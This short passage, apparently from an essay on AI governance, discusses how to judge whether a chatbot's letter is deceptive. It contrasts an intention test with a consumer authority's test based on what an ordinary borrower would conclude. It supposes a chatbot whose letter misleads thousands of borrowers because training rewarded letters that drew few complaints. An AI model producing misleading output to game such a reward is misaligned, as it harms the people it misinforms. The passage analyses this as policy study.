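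Under an intention test, a letter can mislead thousands of people without counting as deceptive. If a chatbot writes C only because its training rewarded letters that drew few complaints, it would be hard to call that deception under either developer's rules. A consumer authority could judge the letter by what an ordinary borrower would conclude from it, without knowing the chatbot's aims.
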